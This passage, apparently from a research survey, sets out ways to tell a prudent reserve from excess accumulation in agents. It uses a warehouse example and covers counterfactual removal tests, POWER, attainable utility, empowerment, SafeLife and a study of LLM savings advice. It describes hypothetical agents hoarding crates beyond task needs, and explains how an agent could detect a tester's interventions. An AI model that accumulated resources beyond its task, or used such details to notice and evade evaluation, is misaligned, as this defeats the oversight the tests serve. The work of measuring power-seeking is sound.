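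Ward and colleagues meet the same problem when identifying an agent's reasons. In their example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, but would keep the money if giving brought only one of these benefits. They look for the smallest set of outcomes that would make keeping the money just as good as giving it. This set includes all three benefits but not the charity's newsletter. Removing holdings in sets addresses the problem for access cards in a similar way, but ten holdings have 1,023 possible sets, and Ward and colleagues call a full search infeasible in practice. A tester can reduce the work by grouping holdings that do the same job and removing each group whole.

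The last difficulty is that the agent may notice the removal. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before the agent settles on its policy, which it can adapt to, from changes made afterwards, which it can't. An agent that finds eight crates missing might reorder, move its stock somewhere safer or report a theft. It might also conclude that crates tend to vanish, which is a good reason to hold more of them. To help correct for these reactions, the tester can run a sham removal, announcing a stocktake but taking nothing, and subtract any resulting change in behaviour from the change seen after a real removal.

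A language-model agent can easily detect a removal from its record of earlier steps, for example if the conversation says that 20 crates arrived but the inventory tool now shows 12. It is better to change the original delivery to 12 crates, so that the history is consistent. Everything after the delivery then has to be rerun, because the environment's replies will change too. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) makes the general point that, for counterfactuals about such agents, a tester can usually rerun the model but needs a simulator to work out how the world would have responded.

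The two runs will also differ in wording, but most of those differences don't matter. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that comparing individual words is often inadequate, because the agent's actions are implicit in free text. They compare higher-level features of the actions instead. In the warehouse, those features would be how many crates the agent ordered and how many it delivered.

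## Telling a prudent reserve from excess accumulation

The 20-crate agent loses no revenue when eight of its crates are removed, so it evidently holds more than it can sell. Under the newsvendor rule, the best stock is 12 crates, two more than the average demand, so some surplus can be right even for a risk-neutral agent.

### The best stock for an agent indifferent to risk

The rule comes from asking whether one more crate would pay for itself. Suppose the agent already has q crates. The extra crate costs 1 coin and brings in 5 coins if demand D turns out to exceed q. Buying it raises expected profit when

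$$5\,P(D>q)>1,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad P(D\le q)<\frac{5-1}{5}=0.8.$$

The agent should therefore keep buying until the chance that its stock covers demand reaches 0.8, which first happens at 12 crates.

*Notes on the Newsvendor Model*, a set of lecture notes, writes the same ratio in terms of the profit lost on an unfilled order, here 4 coins, and the loss on an unsold crate, here 1 coin, which gives 4/(4 + 1). A missed sale loses the agent four times as much as a leftover crate, and this imbalance is the only reason to hold more than the average demand.

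| Crates bought | Profit if demand is 8 | Profit if demand is 10 | Profit if demand is 12 | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 10 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 37.5 |
| 12 | 28 | 38 | 48 | 38 |
| 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 |

The 20-crate agent holds 10 crates more than expected demand. Two of them are therefore a prudent reserve, which adds half a coin to expected profit, and the other eight are excess, which costs 8 coins.

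The size of the reserve depends heavily on the exact figures. If crates sold for less than 4 coins, or cost more than 1.25 coins, the reserve would no longer pay for itself. A tester with slightly wrong figures could easily misjudge the reserve by two crates, though at these prices the mistake would cost an agent only half a coin. The excess is much less sensitive to such errors, because crates 13 to 20 never sell at any price.

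When the margin is thin enough, the best stock is below the average demand. If crates sold for 1.25 coins, the ratio would be 0.2 and the agent should buy only 8. An agent that bought 10 would have a surplus of zero and an excess of two.

### Attitudes to risk

In the warehouse, caution about profit is a reason to hold less, even though people often explain large reserves as caution. Each crate beyond the eighth is a gamble on demand. An agent that cares only about its worst day buys 8 crates and earns 32 coins whatever the demand. A less cautious agent, which maximises the expected value of −1/profit, buys 10.

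The agent that buys 20 crates earns 8 coins less than the agent that buys 12 at every level of demand, so any agent that knows the demand and prefers more profit to less would rather buy 12, however cautious or daring it is. A strong wish to avoid disappointing customers doesn't explain buying 20 either, since 12 crates are already enough to satisfy all of them.

Unlike crates, which add to the risk, savings protect against bad luck. Suppose an agent has 10 coins to spend this year and will receive 10 more next year. It values both years equally, earns no interest, and gets less use from each extra coin it spends in a year. If next year's income is certain, it saves nothing. Now suppose next year's income is either 5 or 15 coins, with equal probability. If the agent's utility is the logarithm of its spending, it saves 1.12 coins. If its utility is c − c²/40, where c is its spending, it still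 saves nothing.

Both versions of this agent are averse to risk, so risk aversion alone can't account for the saving. What matters is how fast the value of an extra coin rises as spending falls. With logarithmic utility, it rises faster and faster, so a coin in the bad year gains more value than a coin in the good year loses. With the other utility, the gain and the loss are equal. In 1990 the economist Miles Kimball defined *prudence* as

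$$-\frac{u'''(c)}{u''(c)},$$

where u is the utility of spending c. When prudence is positive, uncertainty about future income makes the agent save more. It is 2/c for the logarithm and zero for the other function.

Kimball's "prudence" has a narrower meaning than "prudent" does in "prudent reserve". The 12-crate agent is not prudent in Kimball's sense, because its reward equals its profit. If the task reward itself has the curvature that Kimball's prudence requires, the best task policy already includes the extra saving, so that saving is part of the reserve. If only the agent is cautious, the extra saving lowers expected task performance and so counts as excess, even though the agent may not value resources for their own sake.

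### A target that wealth returns to

Over many periods, a consumer's prudence competes with its impatience. *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving* (Carroll and Shanker, 2025) describes a consumer who would spend down its wealth if nothing could go wrong. As its wealth shrinks, the consumer has less protection against shocks and a stronger wish to save. In 1992, Carroll defined the *target* as the level of resources, relative to income, at which prudence and impatience balance. The consumer expects its wealth to rise when it is below the target and to fall when it is above.

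Some consumers have no target level of wealth. In the simplest case, where income doesn't grow or suffer permanent shocks, Carroll and Shanker's condition for a target requires the discount factor times the interest factor (1 plus the interest rate) to be below 1. At 3 percent interest, the product is 0.989 for an agent with a discount factor of 0.96, which meets the condition, and 1.02 for an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, which doesn't. The second agent's wealth may grow without limit, but it isn't hoarding, because the interest it earns by waiting more than offsets its discounting of the future. A tester should check this product before treating steady accumulation as excess, especially as designers often train agents with discount factors of 0.99 or higher.

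Carroll and Shanker also show that a population can have a stable ratio of wealth to income even if no member has a target. When someone's income permanently drops, their ratio rises sharply, but they now account for a smaller share of total income. An average over many agents could therefore hide agents whose holdings drift upwards relative to their income.

*A Direct Test of the Buffer-Stock Model of Saving* (Jappelli, Padula and Pistaferri, 2006) derives a test based on the target and applies it to working-age respondents in Italian surveys from 2002 and 2004. In the model, people with less wealth than their target should save more, and people with more than their target should consume more. For an artificial agent, the tester can set the starting wealth. Given eight free crates, the 12-crate agent should buy four more and the 20-crate agent twelve more. The tester can infer both targets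 from these purchases, but not the reason for either. To find the reason, the tester has to change the risks and see whether the target changes.

### Tests for a trained agent

To make predictions, suppose that the accumulating agent cares about profit but also values each leftover crate at 1.2 coins, and that the building holds 20 crates. It fills the building, because each crate costs 1 coin and is worth at least 1.2 coins to it. The prudent agent cares only about expected profit. Both agents know about each change before they buy.

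| Change | Prudent agent buys | Accumulating agent buys |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 20 |
| Demand is always 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Free insurance pays 4 coins for each unfilled order after the tenth | 10 | 20 |
| The supplier covers any shortage at 1 coin a crate | 8 or fewer | 20 |
| Storage costs 0.5 coins for each crate bought | 10 | 12 |
| One purchase has to serve two rounds | 20 | 20 |

Fixing demand at 10 keeps the average the same but removes the uncertainty, which was the only reason for a reserve. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) models an agent with two separate functions, a reward for the task and a utility that expresses its attitude to risk. It proves that when the environment contains no chance events, the utility doesn't affect which policies are best. Any surplus that remains once demand is fixed must therefore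 have another cause, such as a value placed on crates, a habit, or a failure to understand that demand no longer varies.

A foreseeable change can justify a surplus even when nothing is uncertain. *Solving Heterogeneous General Equilibrium Economic Models with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of a household that knows its wage will fall and saves in advance to keep its consumption steady. The tester should therefore also remove known future shortages, such as a supplier's holiday.

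*Insurance and resupply.* Both offers make a shortage less costly, but their terms matter. If the insurance covered every unfilled order, the agent could buy nothing, fill no orders and collect 40 coins on average. Covering only orders after the tenth removes the reason for a reserve without changing the rest of the business. Similarly, resupply at 1 coin removes any need to buy ahead. If the emergency price were 2 coins, the prudent agent would buy 10 units in advance, and above 4 coins it would go back to buying 12.

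A storage fee of half a coin makes the accumulating agent give up eight crates and the prudent agent only two. A tester who took a strong response to cost as a sign of prudence would therefore mistake each agent for the other. Raising the fee gradually is a better test. The accumulating agent gives up its excess once the fee passes 0.2 coins, which shows that it values a leftover crate at 1.2 coins.

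Shortening the time left can distinguish a prudent agent from an accumulating one. Suppose the supplier comes once, and crates left unsold in the first round can be sold in the second. Total demand then ranges from 16 to 24 crates. Twenty crates cover it with probability 0.69 and 22 cover it with probability 0.94, so the best stock is 22, which exceeds the building's capacity of 20. Both agents therefore fill the building, and their stock doesn't show which is which. If the tester cancels the second round before the purchase, the prudent agent stocks only 12 crates, while the accumulating agent still stocks 20.

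A related sign in a longer run is whether stocks fall as the end approaches. A prudent agent lets its reserve run down because it has fewer days left on which it might need it. This test is fair only if the agent can tell how much time is left, because a policy that doesn't receive the date as an input can't prepare for the last day, however little it values crates. The stock must also have no use after the run ends, since an agent that expects to hand the warehouse to a successor may have good reason to leave it stocked.

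### Scoring the response

One way to summarise a test is to divide the change in the agent's stock by the change in the best stock. A prudent agent scores 1. The accumulating agent scores 0 when demand becomes fixed and 4 when storage becomes expensive. A score far from 1 means something besides the task's risks affects the stock.

*Large Language Newsvendor* reports an experiment that allows this calculation. From the high-margin to the low-margin case, the best order fell by 150 units. Human subjects cut their orders by about 43 units, a score of 0.29. GPT-4 and GPT-4o cut theirs by about 7, a score of 0.05. LLaMA-8B increased its order by 11 units, so its score was slightly negative.

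An agent might respond so weakly to the margin because it fixes on a familiar number. *AIM-Bench* (2025), which tests language models as inventory managers, suggests average demand and the most recent demand as candidates. An agent that fixes on the average would hold about the same stock at every margin. A tester can detect an agent that follows recent demand by comparing its orders after busy and quiet days when the odds for the next day's demand are the same.

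### How learned savers compare with the optimum

Economists have trained reinforcement learners on saving problems with known solutions, and the results show how far ordinary training can miss the right reserve. In *Learning from zero* (Shi, 2021), agents divided each period's output between consumption and investment, and their reward was the logarithm of consumption. The best policy is to invest a fixed share of output, 39.6 percent with Shi's baseline settings.

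The agents differed only in how much they randomly varied their choices to explore. After equally long training, the agent with medium exploration came very close to the best policy. When the economy changed permanently in one experiment, the agent that explored most invested nearly everything, and the one that explored least consumed almost everything. The heavy investor had the same reward function as the others and received less reward than the agent with medium exploration. Its accumulation was excessive, but it came from how the agent trained, so it would be wrong to infer that the agent valued capital.

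Kaplowitz (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior*, found that bad luck is another source of error. The simulated households start with an accurate estimate of what savings are worth, stored in a neural network, and adjust it after every period. In one experiment, two households began with the same assets, but one was then unemployed for four quarters while the other kept its job. Afterwards, the unlucky household's policy was to consume less than the optimum when its assets were low, while the other's was to consume more than the optimum at every level of assets.

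The odds of losing a job had not changed, and neither household kept an explicit estimate of them. A few bad surprises had distorted the unlucky household's estimate of the future, which made it save too much. Real households show a similar pattern. Kaplowitz cites Malmendier and Shen, who found that people with more unemployment in their past consume less than others with the same income, wealth and employment status.

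In long simulations, Kaplowitz's households seem to return towards the optimum, because they adjust less and less to each new surprise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contrasts Shi's agents, which approach the best policy in the long run, with Kaplowitz's, which have not yet reached it. A deployed agent may have stopped learning at any point on the way to the best policy. If a tester can retrain the agent several times with different random events, and the surplus appears only after unlucky runs, it is probably an error from incomplete learning.

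### Savings advice from language models

The closest thing to a full set of these tests on current technology is a study of advice about other people's money. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write requests for financial advice and gave the 952 usable sets to GPT-5.2. They then simulated people who followed its advice every year of their adult lives, with random job losses and investment returns, and compared the results with a computed optimum.

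The advice did vary with risk. The recommended saving rate rose by about 4 percentage points when a request mentioned worries about the wider economy, such as inflation or recession, and fell by about 10 points when a request mentioned financial hardship. Nearly every simulated person who followed the advice had at least 10,000 dollars by age 30.

But the advice made little use of the reserve after a job loss. Simulated income fell by about half, and recommended spending fell by about as much. In the computed optimum, spending hardly changed, because people drew on their savings. The advice also ran savings down too slowly in retirement. More than 98 percent of recommended withdrawals were at or below 4 percent of assets, whereas almost nobody in the optimal model withdrew so little.

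Choukhmane and colleagues had to give the optimal model a discount factor of 1.034 to match the wealth that people built up under the advice. At that rate, spending thirty years from now would weigh about 2.7 times as much as spending today. The discount factor was 1.054 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.032 for the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

These numbers could reflect a wish by the model to see people grow rich, but several more ordinary explanations also fit. People may want to leave money to their children, though few of the requests mentioned it. The model may also set high targets because people tend to save less than they intend to. Or it may be repeating common rules of thumb. Almost a third of its recommended saving rates were multiples of 10 percent, and 4 percent is a well-known rule for retirement withdrawals.

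Two results suggest that the advice came from rules of thumb. Even with the extreme discount factor, the optimal model withdrew money faster in retirement than the advice did, so unusual patience can't fully explain the advice. And when the researchers used a structured request that gave the person's full financial situation and mentioned planning over a lifetime, the implied discount factor fell to 0.990 and the advice relied less on round numbers. Rewording the question should have less effect on a settled preference for wealth. These results don't show how the models would manage their own holdings, but the same comparisons would work for an agent with a budget.

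### What the other measures leave out

Surplus over expected demand, reachability, POWER and empowerment can't separate a reserve from excess on their own, because none of them depends on what a shortage would cost. For the 12-crate agent, the best stock is 12 crates when each sells for 5 coins, but only 8 when each sells for 1.25 coins, so at the lower price the agent has an excess of four. Its surplus over expected demand is two crates at both prices. The demand and the tariff are also the same, so the agent has the same leftovers and the same choice of end states, and the other three measures don't change either.

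These measures can also give a high score to holdings that the task fully justifies. When one purchase has to serve two rounds, the best the agent can do is fill the building. After the first round, it has 8, 10 or 12 crates left, as many as the hoarder has after a single round. If trading were open at that point, its average POWER and average empowerment would match the hoarder's, at 0.73 and 1.44 bits. Subtracting the scores of the best task policy corrects this, but the distinction between reserve and excess then comes from solving for that policy, and the measure only provides units for the remainder.

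The counterfactual value of holdings includes the task's risks, but the tester must compare it with what the holdings cost. At a price of 1.25 coins, removing crates 11 and 12 loses 0.625 coins of expected revenue. The agent paid 2 coins for them, so it shouldn't have bought them, but keeping them is still sensible if it can't return them. A score for acquisitiveness should therefore assess the decision to buy separately from the decision to keep, using the purchase price for buying and the resale price for keeping.

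### Whether behaviour can reveal a motive

Any hoard can look sensible under some belief about the future. The 20-crate agent would be right to buy 20 if demand had at least a 1/5 chance of reaching 20. An agent that believed this would also pass most of the tests above, since it would cut its stock when the tester fixed demand or offered suitable insurance.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) turned this kind of defence into a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward function paired with a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, so the policy alone cannot rule out any reward function.

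Armstrong and Mindermann show that picking the simplest pair that fits doesn't work, because some of the simplest pairs are absurd. In the warehouse example, one such pair is an agent with no goals whose planner always outputs "buy 20". In another, the agent is rewarded for doing whatever it does. A third reverses both the reward and the planner, so the agent wants the opposite of what the original agent wants and is as bad as possible at getting it. In general, this reversal gives a pair about as simple as the original. An agent that loves crates and plans well is therefore about as easy to describe as one that hates crates and plans perversely.

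Running more tests doesn't remove the difficulty, because the absurd pairs fit the agent's whole policy, which covers what it would do in every situation, including every row of the table of tests. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply them. They infer that people must share such assumptions, since people often agree about each other's motives and mistakes.

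The theorem matters less for measuring acquisitiveness than it first seems to, because the excess of eight crates follows from the price, the cost, the demand and the number of crates bought. It would be the same whether the agent liked crates, disliked them or had no goals. The tester has to assume what the task is and how demand behaves, but can state and check both assumptions. For example, if the probability of an order for 20 crates on any given day were 1/5, thirty days in a row without one would happen only about once in 800 tries.

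The theorem has more force against claims about motive, but modest assumptions still let the tests rule out several explanations. Suppose the agent understands the announcements and tends to choose what serves its goals. If it still buys 20 crates when demand is fixed at 10, neither caution nor mistaken forecasts can explain the surplus. If it stops overbuying once storage costs more than 0.2 coins, blind habit can't explain it either. The agent may still value the crates themselves or plan to trade them for machines, and the interventions on its reasons can help distinguish these two explanations.

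Research on inferring goals from behaviour supports this cautious optimism. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study an observer who can choose several environments in which to watch an agent. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this can settle much of the ordinary ambiguity about rewards when the agent acts optimally, but the problem they study arises when the agent does not.

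The results for attitudes to risk are similar. Lazzati and Metelli show that two attitudes can fit everything an agent does in one environment but have no best policy in common in another. They also prove that observing the agent's best policies in every possible environment would identify its attitude uniquely, if the observer knows the task reward and the agent acts optimally. Nobody can run every environment, but *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023) makes the problem more manageable by assuming a finite list of candidate attitudes that includes the true one. A tester of acquisitiveness can do much the same by listing the rival explanations in advance and choosing the changes on which their predictions differ most, though the conclusion may be wrong if the list omits the true explanation.

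## Computing the scores in large environments

A tester can score the warehouse by hand because it has so few states. Realistic environments are much larger, partly because holdings multiply the number of states. Twenty access cards that an agent may or may not hold give about a million combinations, and ten more cards bring the total to about a billion.

The number of states hardly affects how much computation two of the measures need. A surplus count takes one pass through the agent's log, although estimating the agent's needs may take more work. The counterfactual value of holdings requires pairs of runs from a saved state, and the number of pairs depends on how much the results vary. The other measures are harder to compute in large environments because they depend on what the agent *could* do.

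### The cost of exact calculation

Full reachability requires a value for every pair of states. A million states make a trillion pairs, and storing a four-byte number for each would take four terabytes. POWER and attainable utility don't require a value for every pair, but they do require solving a separate problem for each goal.

To compare computing times, suppose an environment has a million states, with five actions in each state and two possible results for each action. One sweep of value iteration then adds up ten million terms. Solving each problem at γ = 0.99 requires 460 sweeps, or 4.6 billion terms. The times below are based on a speed of a billion terms per second.

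| Calculation | Problems to solve | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility with five goals | 5 | 23 seconds |
| POWER with 738 sampled goals | 738 | 57 minutes |
| Reachability of every state from every other | 1,000,000 | 53 days |

Each solved problem gives a value for every state at once, so scoring a second agent in the same environment costs almost nothing extra.

A tester rarely needs all the pairs. In the warehouse only the four end states matter, so four problems are enough. A tester who doesn't know which states matter can pick destinations at random and average the results. But if only four of a million states matter, a small random sample will almost certainly miss all four.

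Exact empowerment has a different problem, because the computation it requires depends on the number of action sequences. With 17 actions and a horizon of ten steps, there are about two trillion sequences, and the closed-loop version also requires considering every way of reacting to events.

### How many goals to sample

POWER is an average over infinitely many goals, and a sample gives only an estimate of it. Turner bounds the error with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent numbers that lie between fixed limits b and c. If μ is the true average and X̄ is the average of n draws, then

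$$P\big(|\bar X-\mu|\ge\varepsilon\big)\;\le\;2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{(c-b)^2}\right).$$

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does the normalised value of each sampled goal, and c − b is 1. To be within 0.05 of the true POWER with 95 percent confidence, set ε to 0.05 and require the right-hand side to be at most 0.05. Solving for n gives

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times 0.05^2}=\frac{3.689}{0.005}\approx 737.8,$$

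so 738 goals are enough. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula. A larger environment makes each problem harder to solve but doesn't require more of them.

Other requirements change the number.

| Quantity to estimate with 95 percent confidence | Goals needed |
|---|---|
| POWER of one state, within 0.05 | 738 |
| POWER of one state, within 0.01 | 18,445 |
| POWER of a million states, all within 0.05 at once | 3,501 |
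| Difference between two states, within 0.05, when one offers everything the other does | 738 |
| Difference between two states, within 0.05, in general | 2,952 |

The last row is four times the first because a difference can lie between −1 and 1, which doubles the range. Turner proves the same bound for the attainable-utility penalty, with randomly drawn goals and values normalised in the same way.

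Hoeffding's inequality gives a worst-case sample size, and fewer samples are usually enough. For the warehouse after a demand of 10, estimating the difference between the two agents to within 0.05 would take about 110 goals if both agents face the same goals, and about 190 if each faces separate goals.

All these numbers depend on the tester solving each sampled problem exactly. Turner notes that value iteration takes time polynomial in the number of states and actions, so a million states may be manageable. But every extra access card doubles the number of states, so exact solutions become impractical as cards are added.

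### One network for many goals

Researchers usually replace an exact solution with a neural network that learns values from experience. Training a separate network for each of 738 goals would take a lot of compute, so they train one network that takes the goal as an input.

If every goal is to reach some state g, the result is a *goal-conditioned value function*, V(s, g). When trained on the reward used for reachability, V(s, g) estimates how reachable g is from s. Krakovna and colleagues used such a network in their future-task experiments to learn the values of all the goal states together. A tester with such a network can average its output over sampled goals without solving anything further.

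Learning long routes is hard, since the value of a distant goal depends on the values of all the states in between. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, shorten this chain for deterministic environments. They cut a recorded route from s to g at its midpoint w and use the fact that the values multiply:

$$V(s,g)=V(s,w)\,V(w,g).$$

The method keeps halving each route until only single steps remain, then trains from the shortest pieces upwards. A 1,000-step route needs about ten levels of halving, whereas ordinary one-step updates may need a chain of a thousand. A second training objective joins pieces of different recordings to find routes that no single recording contains. On the five hardest long-horizon tasks in OGBench, a benchmark of goal-reaching problems, the method raised the best average score from 55 to 64. So goal-conditioned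 values can still be quite inaccurate on long tasks.

Reaching a state is only one kind of goal. *Successor features* handle others by separating what a policy does from what its results are worth. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea back to the *successor representation*, a record of how much discounted time a policy spends in each state. Multiplying those times by the states' rewards and adding up gives the policy's value for any reward function. Successor features do the same with a short list of features φ in place of individual states. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights w, then

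$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\psi^{\pi}(s,a)\cdot w,$$

where ψ is the discounted total of each feature that the policy π will collect after taking action a.

In the warehouse, the natural features are the four end states. With ten crates left, an agent could decline to trade, buy one machine or buy two, and these three policies form a library. For the auxiliary goal in the attainable-utility example, the policies have normalised values of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2, and the best is 0.6. Each further goal takes three multiplications instead of a round of value iteration.

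The accuracy of the estimate depends on the policies in the library. If none of them buys two machines, the estimated POWER of ten crates drops from 3/4 to 2/3. *Generalised policy improvement* helps somewhat by choosing, at every step, the action with the highest estimated value under any policy in the library. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) includes a theorem supporting the intuition that an agent should do well on a new task if it has already met a similar one. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to rewards that the features can't express exactly.

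The features also limit which goals the tester can draw. Independent random rewards on a million states would need a million features, so a short list works only if the tester has already decided which differences between outcomes matter.

Newer methods learn a whole family of policies instead of a fixed library. *Forward–backward representations* compress the environment's dynamics so that a small sample of rewards is enough to pick out a policy for a new goal. But this policy can be poor. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) traces this to approximation errors in the original training, which can make the method choose a policy from the wrong part of the family. Di Ventura and colleagues divide the total error of such methods into inference, reward and approximation errors, none of which is reduced by sampling more goals.

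### Errors that look like differences in power

Hoeffding's inequality accounts for random sampling error, but not for a network that gets every value wrong in the same direction. If every estimate is 0.1 too high, their average is also 0.1 too high, whether there are 738 estimates or a million.

Errors in learned scores tend to depend on how familiar a state is from training. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that training forward–backward representations on a fixed set of recordings can introduce extrapolation errors outside that set. An error that was the same everywhere would cancel when the tester subtracts one agent's score from the other's, but two agents that behave differently will usually visit states of different familiarity, so part of the error remains.

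POWER estimates from a trained value network can fail to reveal a hoard. Suppose a tester trains the network on logs from the 12-crate agent, which never has more than four crates left. The logs contain no trading, so the network may value ten crates much like four. The estimated POWER would then be 0.50 for both agents, even though the true values differ by 0.25.

It can also make a state appear to offer more power than it does. Suppose an agent in an unfamiliar state has three options, each worth exactly 0.5 for a certain goal, and the network's estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.585, because the highest estimate tends to be one that is too high. In a familiar state with the same options, where the standard deviation might be 0.02, the highest averages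 0.517. The unfamiliar state therefore appears to offer almost 0.07 more power. Jeon and Lee point out that repeated updates of this kind can amplify overestimates as they pass from state to state.

Attainable utility has a similar fault, because it takes the absolute value of a difference. Even when an action changes nothing, the average penalty is about 0.11 if the two estimates being compared each have a standard error of 0.1. An agent that spends its time in poorly learned states would therefore seem to gain and lose abilities constantly.

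Small errors also matter more when the goal is far away. *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) analyses how the gap between better and worse choices shrinks with distance from the goal, until small errors can obscure it. At γ = 0.99, being one step closer to a goal raises reachability by 0.009 when the goal is ten steps away, but by only 0.00007 when it is 500 steps away. *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that learned values can rank states in the wrong order over long horizons.

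Networks also tend to give similar values to states that look similar. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this as a fundamental bottleneck, because values spread between points that are close in space even when travel between them takes a long time, as with two points on either side of a long wall. In the warehouse, four crates look much like five, but the agent needs five to buy a machine.

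A tester can limit these errors by training the network on equal amounts of experience from both agents' states, including attempts at other goals there. The tester can also run the learned policies and record what they earn. This removes overestimates, because a policy can't earn more than the optimal value except by chance. Underestimates remain, because a policy that hasn't learned to use ten crates will earn too little with them.

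### SafeLife, the main early attempt at scale

In 2020, Turner and colleagues applied attainable utility, previously used in gridworlds with dozens of states, to SafeLife, a game with billions of states. Wainwright and Eckersley designed SafeLife for studying side effects and described it in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). It uses the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent walks around the grid, creating and destroying cells. It earns points for building patterns in marked squares or for removing red cells. Green cells earn it nothing, and any disturbance to them counts as a side effect.

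Even a board of 26 by 26 cells, each either alive or dead, has more than 10²⁰³ possible arrangements. Wainwright and Eckersley observe that in levels with random events, nearly every state an agent visits is unique, which makes reachability measures especially hard to use.

Turner and colleagues couldn't give each state its own random reward, because no network could have learned the values in a reasonable time. They trained in three stages instead:

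1. For 100,000 steps, an agent moved at random and collected pictures of the board. An *autoencoder*, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it, learned to reduce each picture to a single number. That number became the only auxiliary goal.
2. For the next 1 million steps, a second network learned the action values for this goal.
3. For the last 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on the task reward minus the attainable-utility penalty, whose weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

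The baseline was an agent trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, on the task reward alone. One task needed an extra million steps.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | Task reward, compared with the ordinary agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
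| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

The method took only 8 GPU-hours per trial, compared with 6 for the ordinary agent. A tester who wants to score a finished agent needs only the first two stages, because the third trains the agent.

A cruder penalty counted every cell that differed from the starting board. On the second and fourth tasks, the agent with this penalty caused fewer side effects than the agent with the attainable-utility penalty. Those boards changed little by themselves, so counting changes was close to counting side effects. When cells appeared at random, the agent with the cruder penalty wandered and usually earned no reward.

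In the earlier gridworlds, adding auxiliary goals had reduced side effects without hurting the task. In SafeLife, one goal worked well, but Turner and colleagues were surprised by how poorly four and eight did, and they left the cause open. They also found that compressing each picture to more numbers usually led to more side effects, probably because the resulting goals were harder to learn. That doesn't explain why adding goals hurt, because by the paper's description, the comparison of one, two, four and eight goals kept the compressed picture at a single number, so the extra goals were copies or rescalings of the same goal. Averaging several estimates of one goal should, if anything, make the penalty steadier.

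The SafeLife results are better evidence that a learned penalty can improve behaviour than that it measures anything accurately. Even an inaccurate penalty can work if it is higher for destructive actions than for harmless ones. Turner and colleagues also suspect that their penalty made the task easier to learn, since the agent sometimes improved faster with it than without it. Nobody can compute the exact values in SafeLife to check the learned ones against them.

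Measuring acquisitiveness with a single goal is also risky, because a random goal in the warehouse has a one-in-three chance of missing the hoard. The autoencoder adds another risk. It learns from pictures of random play, and an agent that acts at random seldom accumulates much, so the autoencoder may not have learned to describe a hoard.

Chance affects the baseline too. To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley sample 1,000 states from a run with the agent and 1,000 from a run in which it does nothing, then compute how much the average cell densities in one set must shift to match those in the other. Two do-nothing runs compared with each other should score zero, but on boards with random events they differ by about 10 percent of the average number of randomly generated cells. Tests of acquisitiveness should also score the baseline policy against itself to measure this background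 level.

### Estimating empowerment from learned skills

Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, estimate empowerment by counting, in effect, how many different things an agent can learn to do from a given state. They train a policy that takes a random vector z, called a *skill*, and behaves differently for each one. A classifier then sees the starting state s₀ and a later state s₊ and estimates which skill was in use. The better the classifier does, the more control the skills have over the future. If q is the classifier's estimate and p(z) is the probability of picking skill z, then

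$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{q(z\mid s_0,s_+)}{p(z)}\right]\;\le\;\text{empowerment of }s_0.$$

With ten crates left in the warehouse, three skills could lead to three different end states. A perfect classifier would identify the skill every time, so the estimate would equal the exact value of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If training discovered only two of the three options, the estimate would be 1 bit.

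Ji and colleagues tested the method in a fast version of Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights enemies. Each observation has 1,345 numbers, and the player has 17 actions. A second policy learned to seek states with high estimated empowerment. After a billion steps, it unlocked 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run without any reward for them, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method of this kind. The empowerment estimates rose as it collected wood, saplings and other materials.

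The most useful detail for measuring acquisitiveness is that they defined empowerment over the player's inventory alone. Otherwise the agent could have scored well by learning to control its own hunger or health, including by making itself ill. A tester can similarly define empowerment over a list of the agent's holdings, so that light switches and parking bays don't affect the score either.

The estimate is sensitive to technical choices. In a simulated ant with 42 variables, one version of the classifier overfitted to tiny movements and gave high scores to meaningless behaviour. The alternative version avoided this but collapsed in Crafter, where the first version worked best. Comparisons between agents can also mislead, because the difference between two lower bounds can be too high or too low. If training finds every skill available to one agent but only half of those available to another,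 the first will look more powerful relative to the second than it is.

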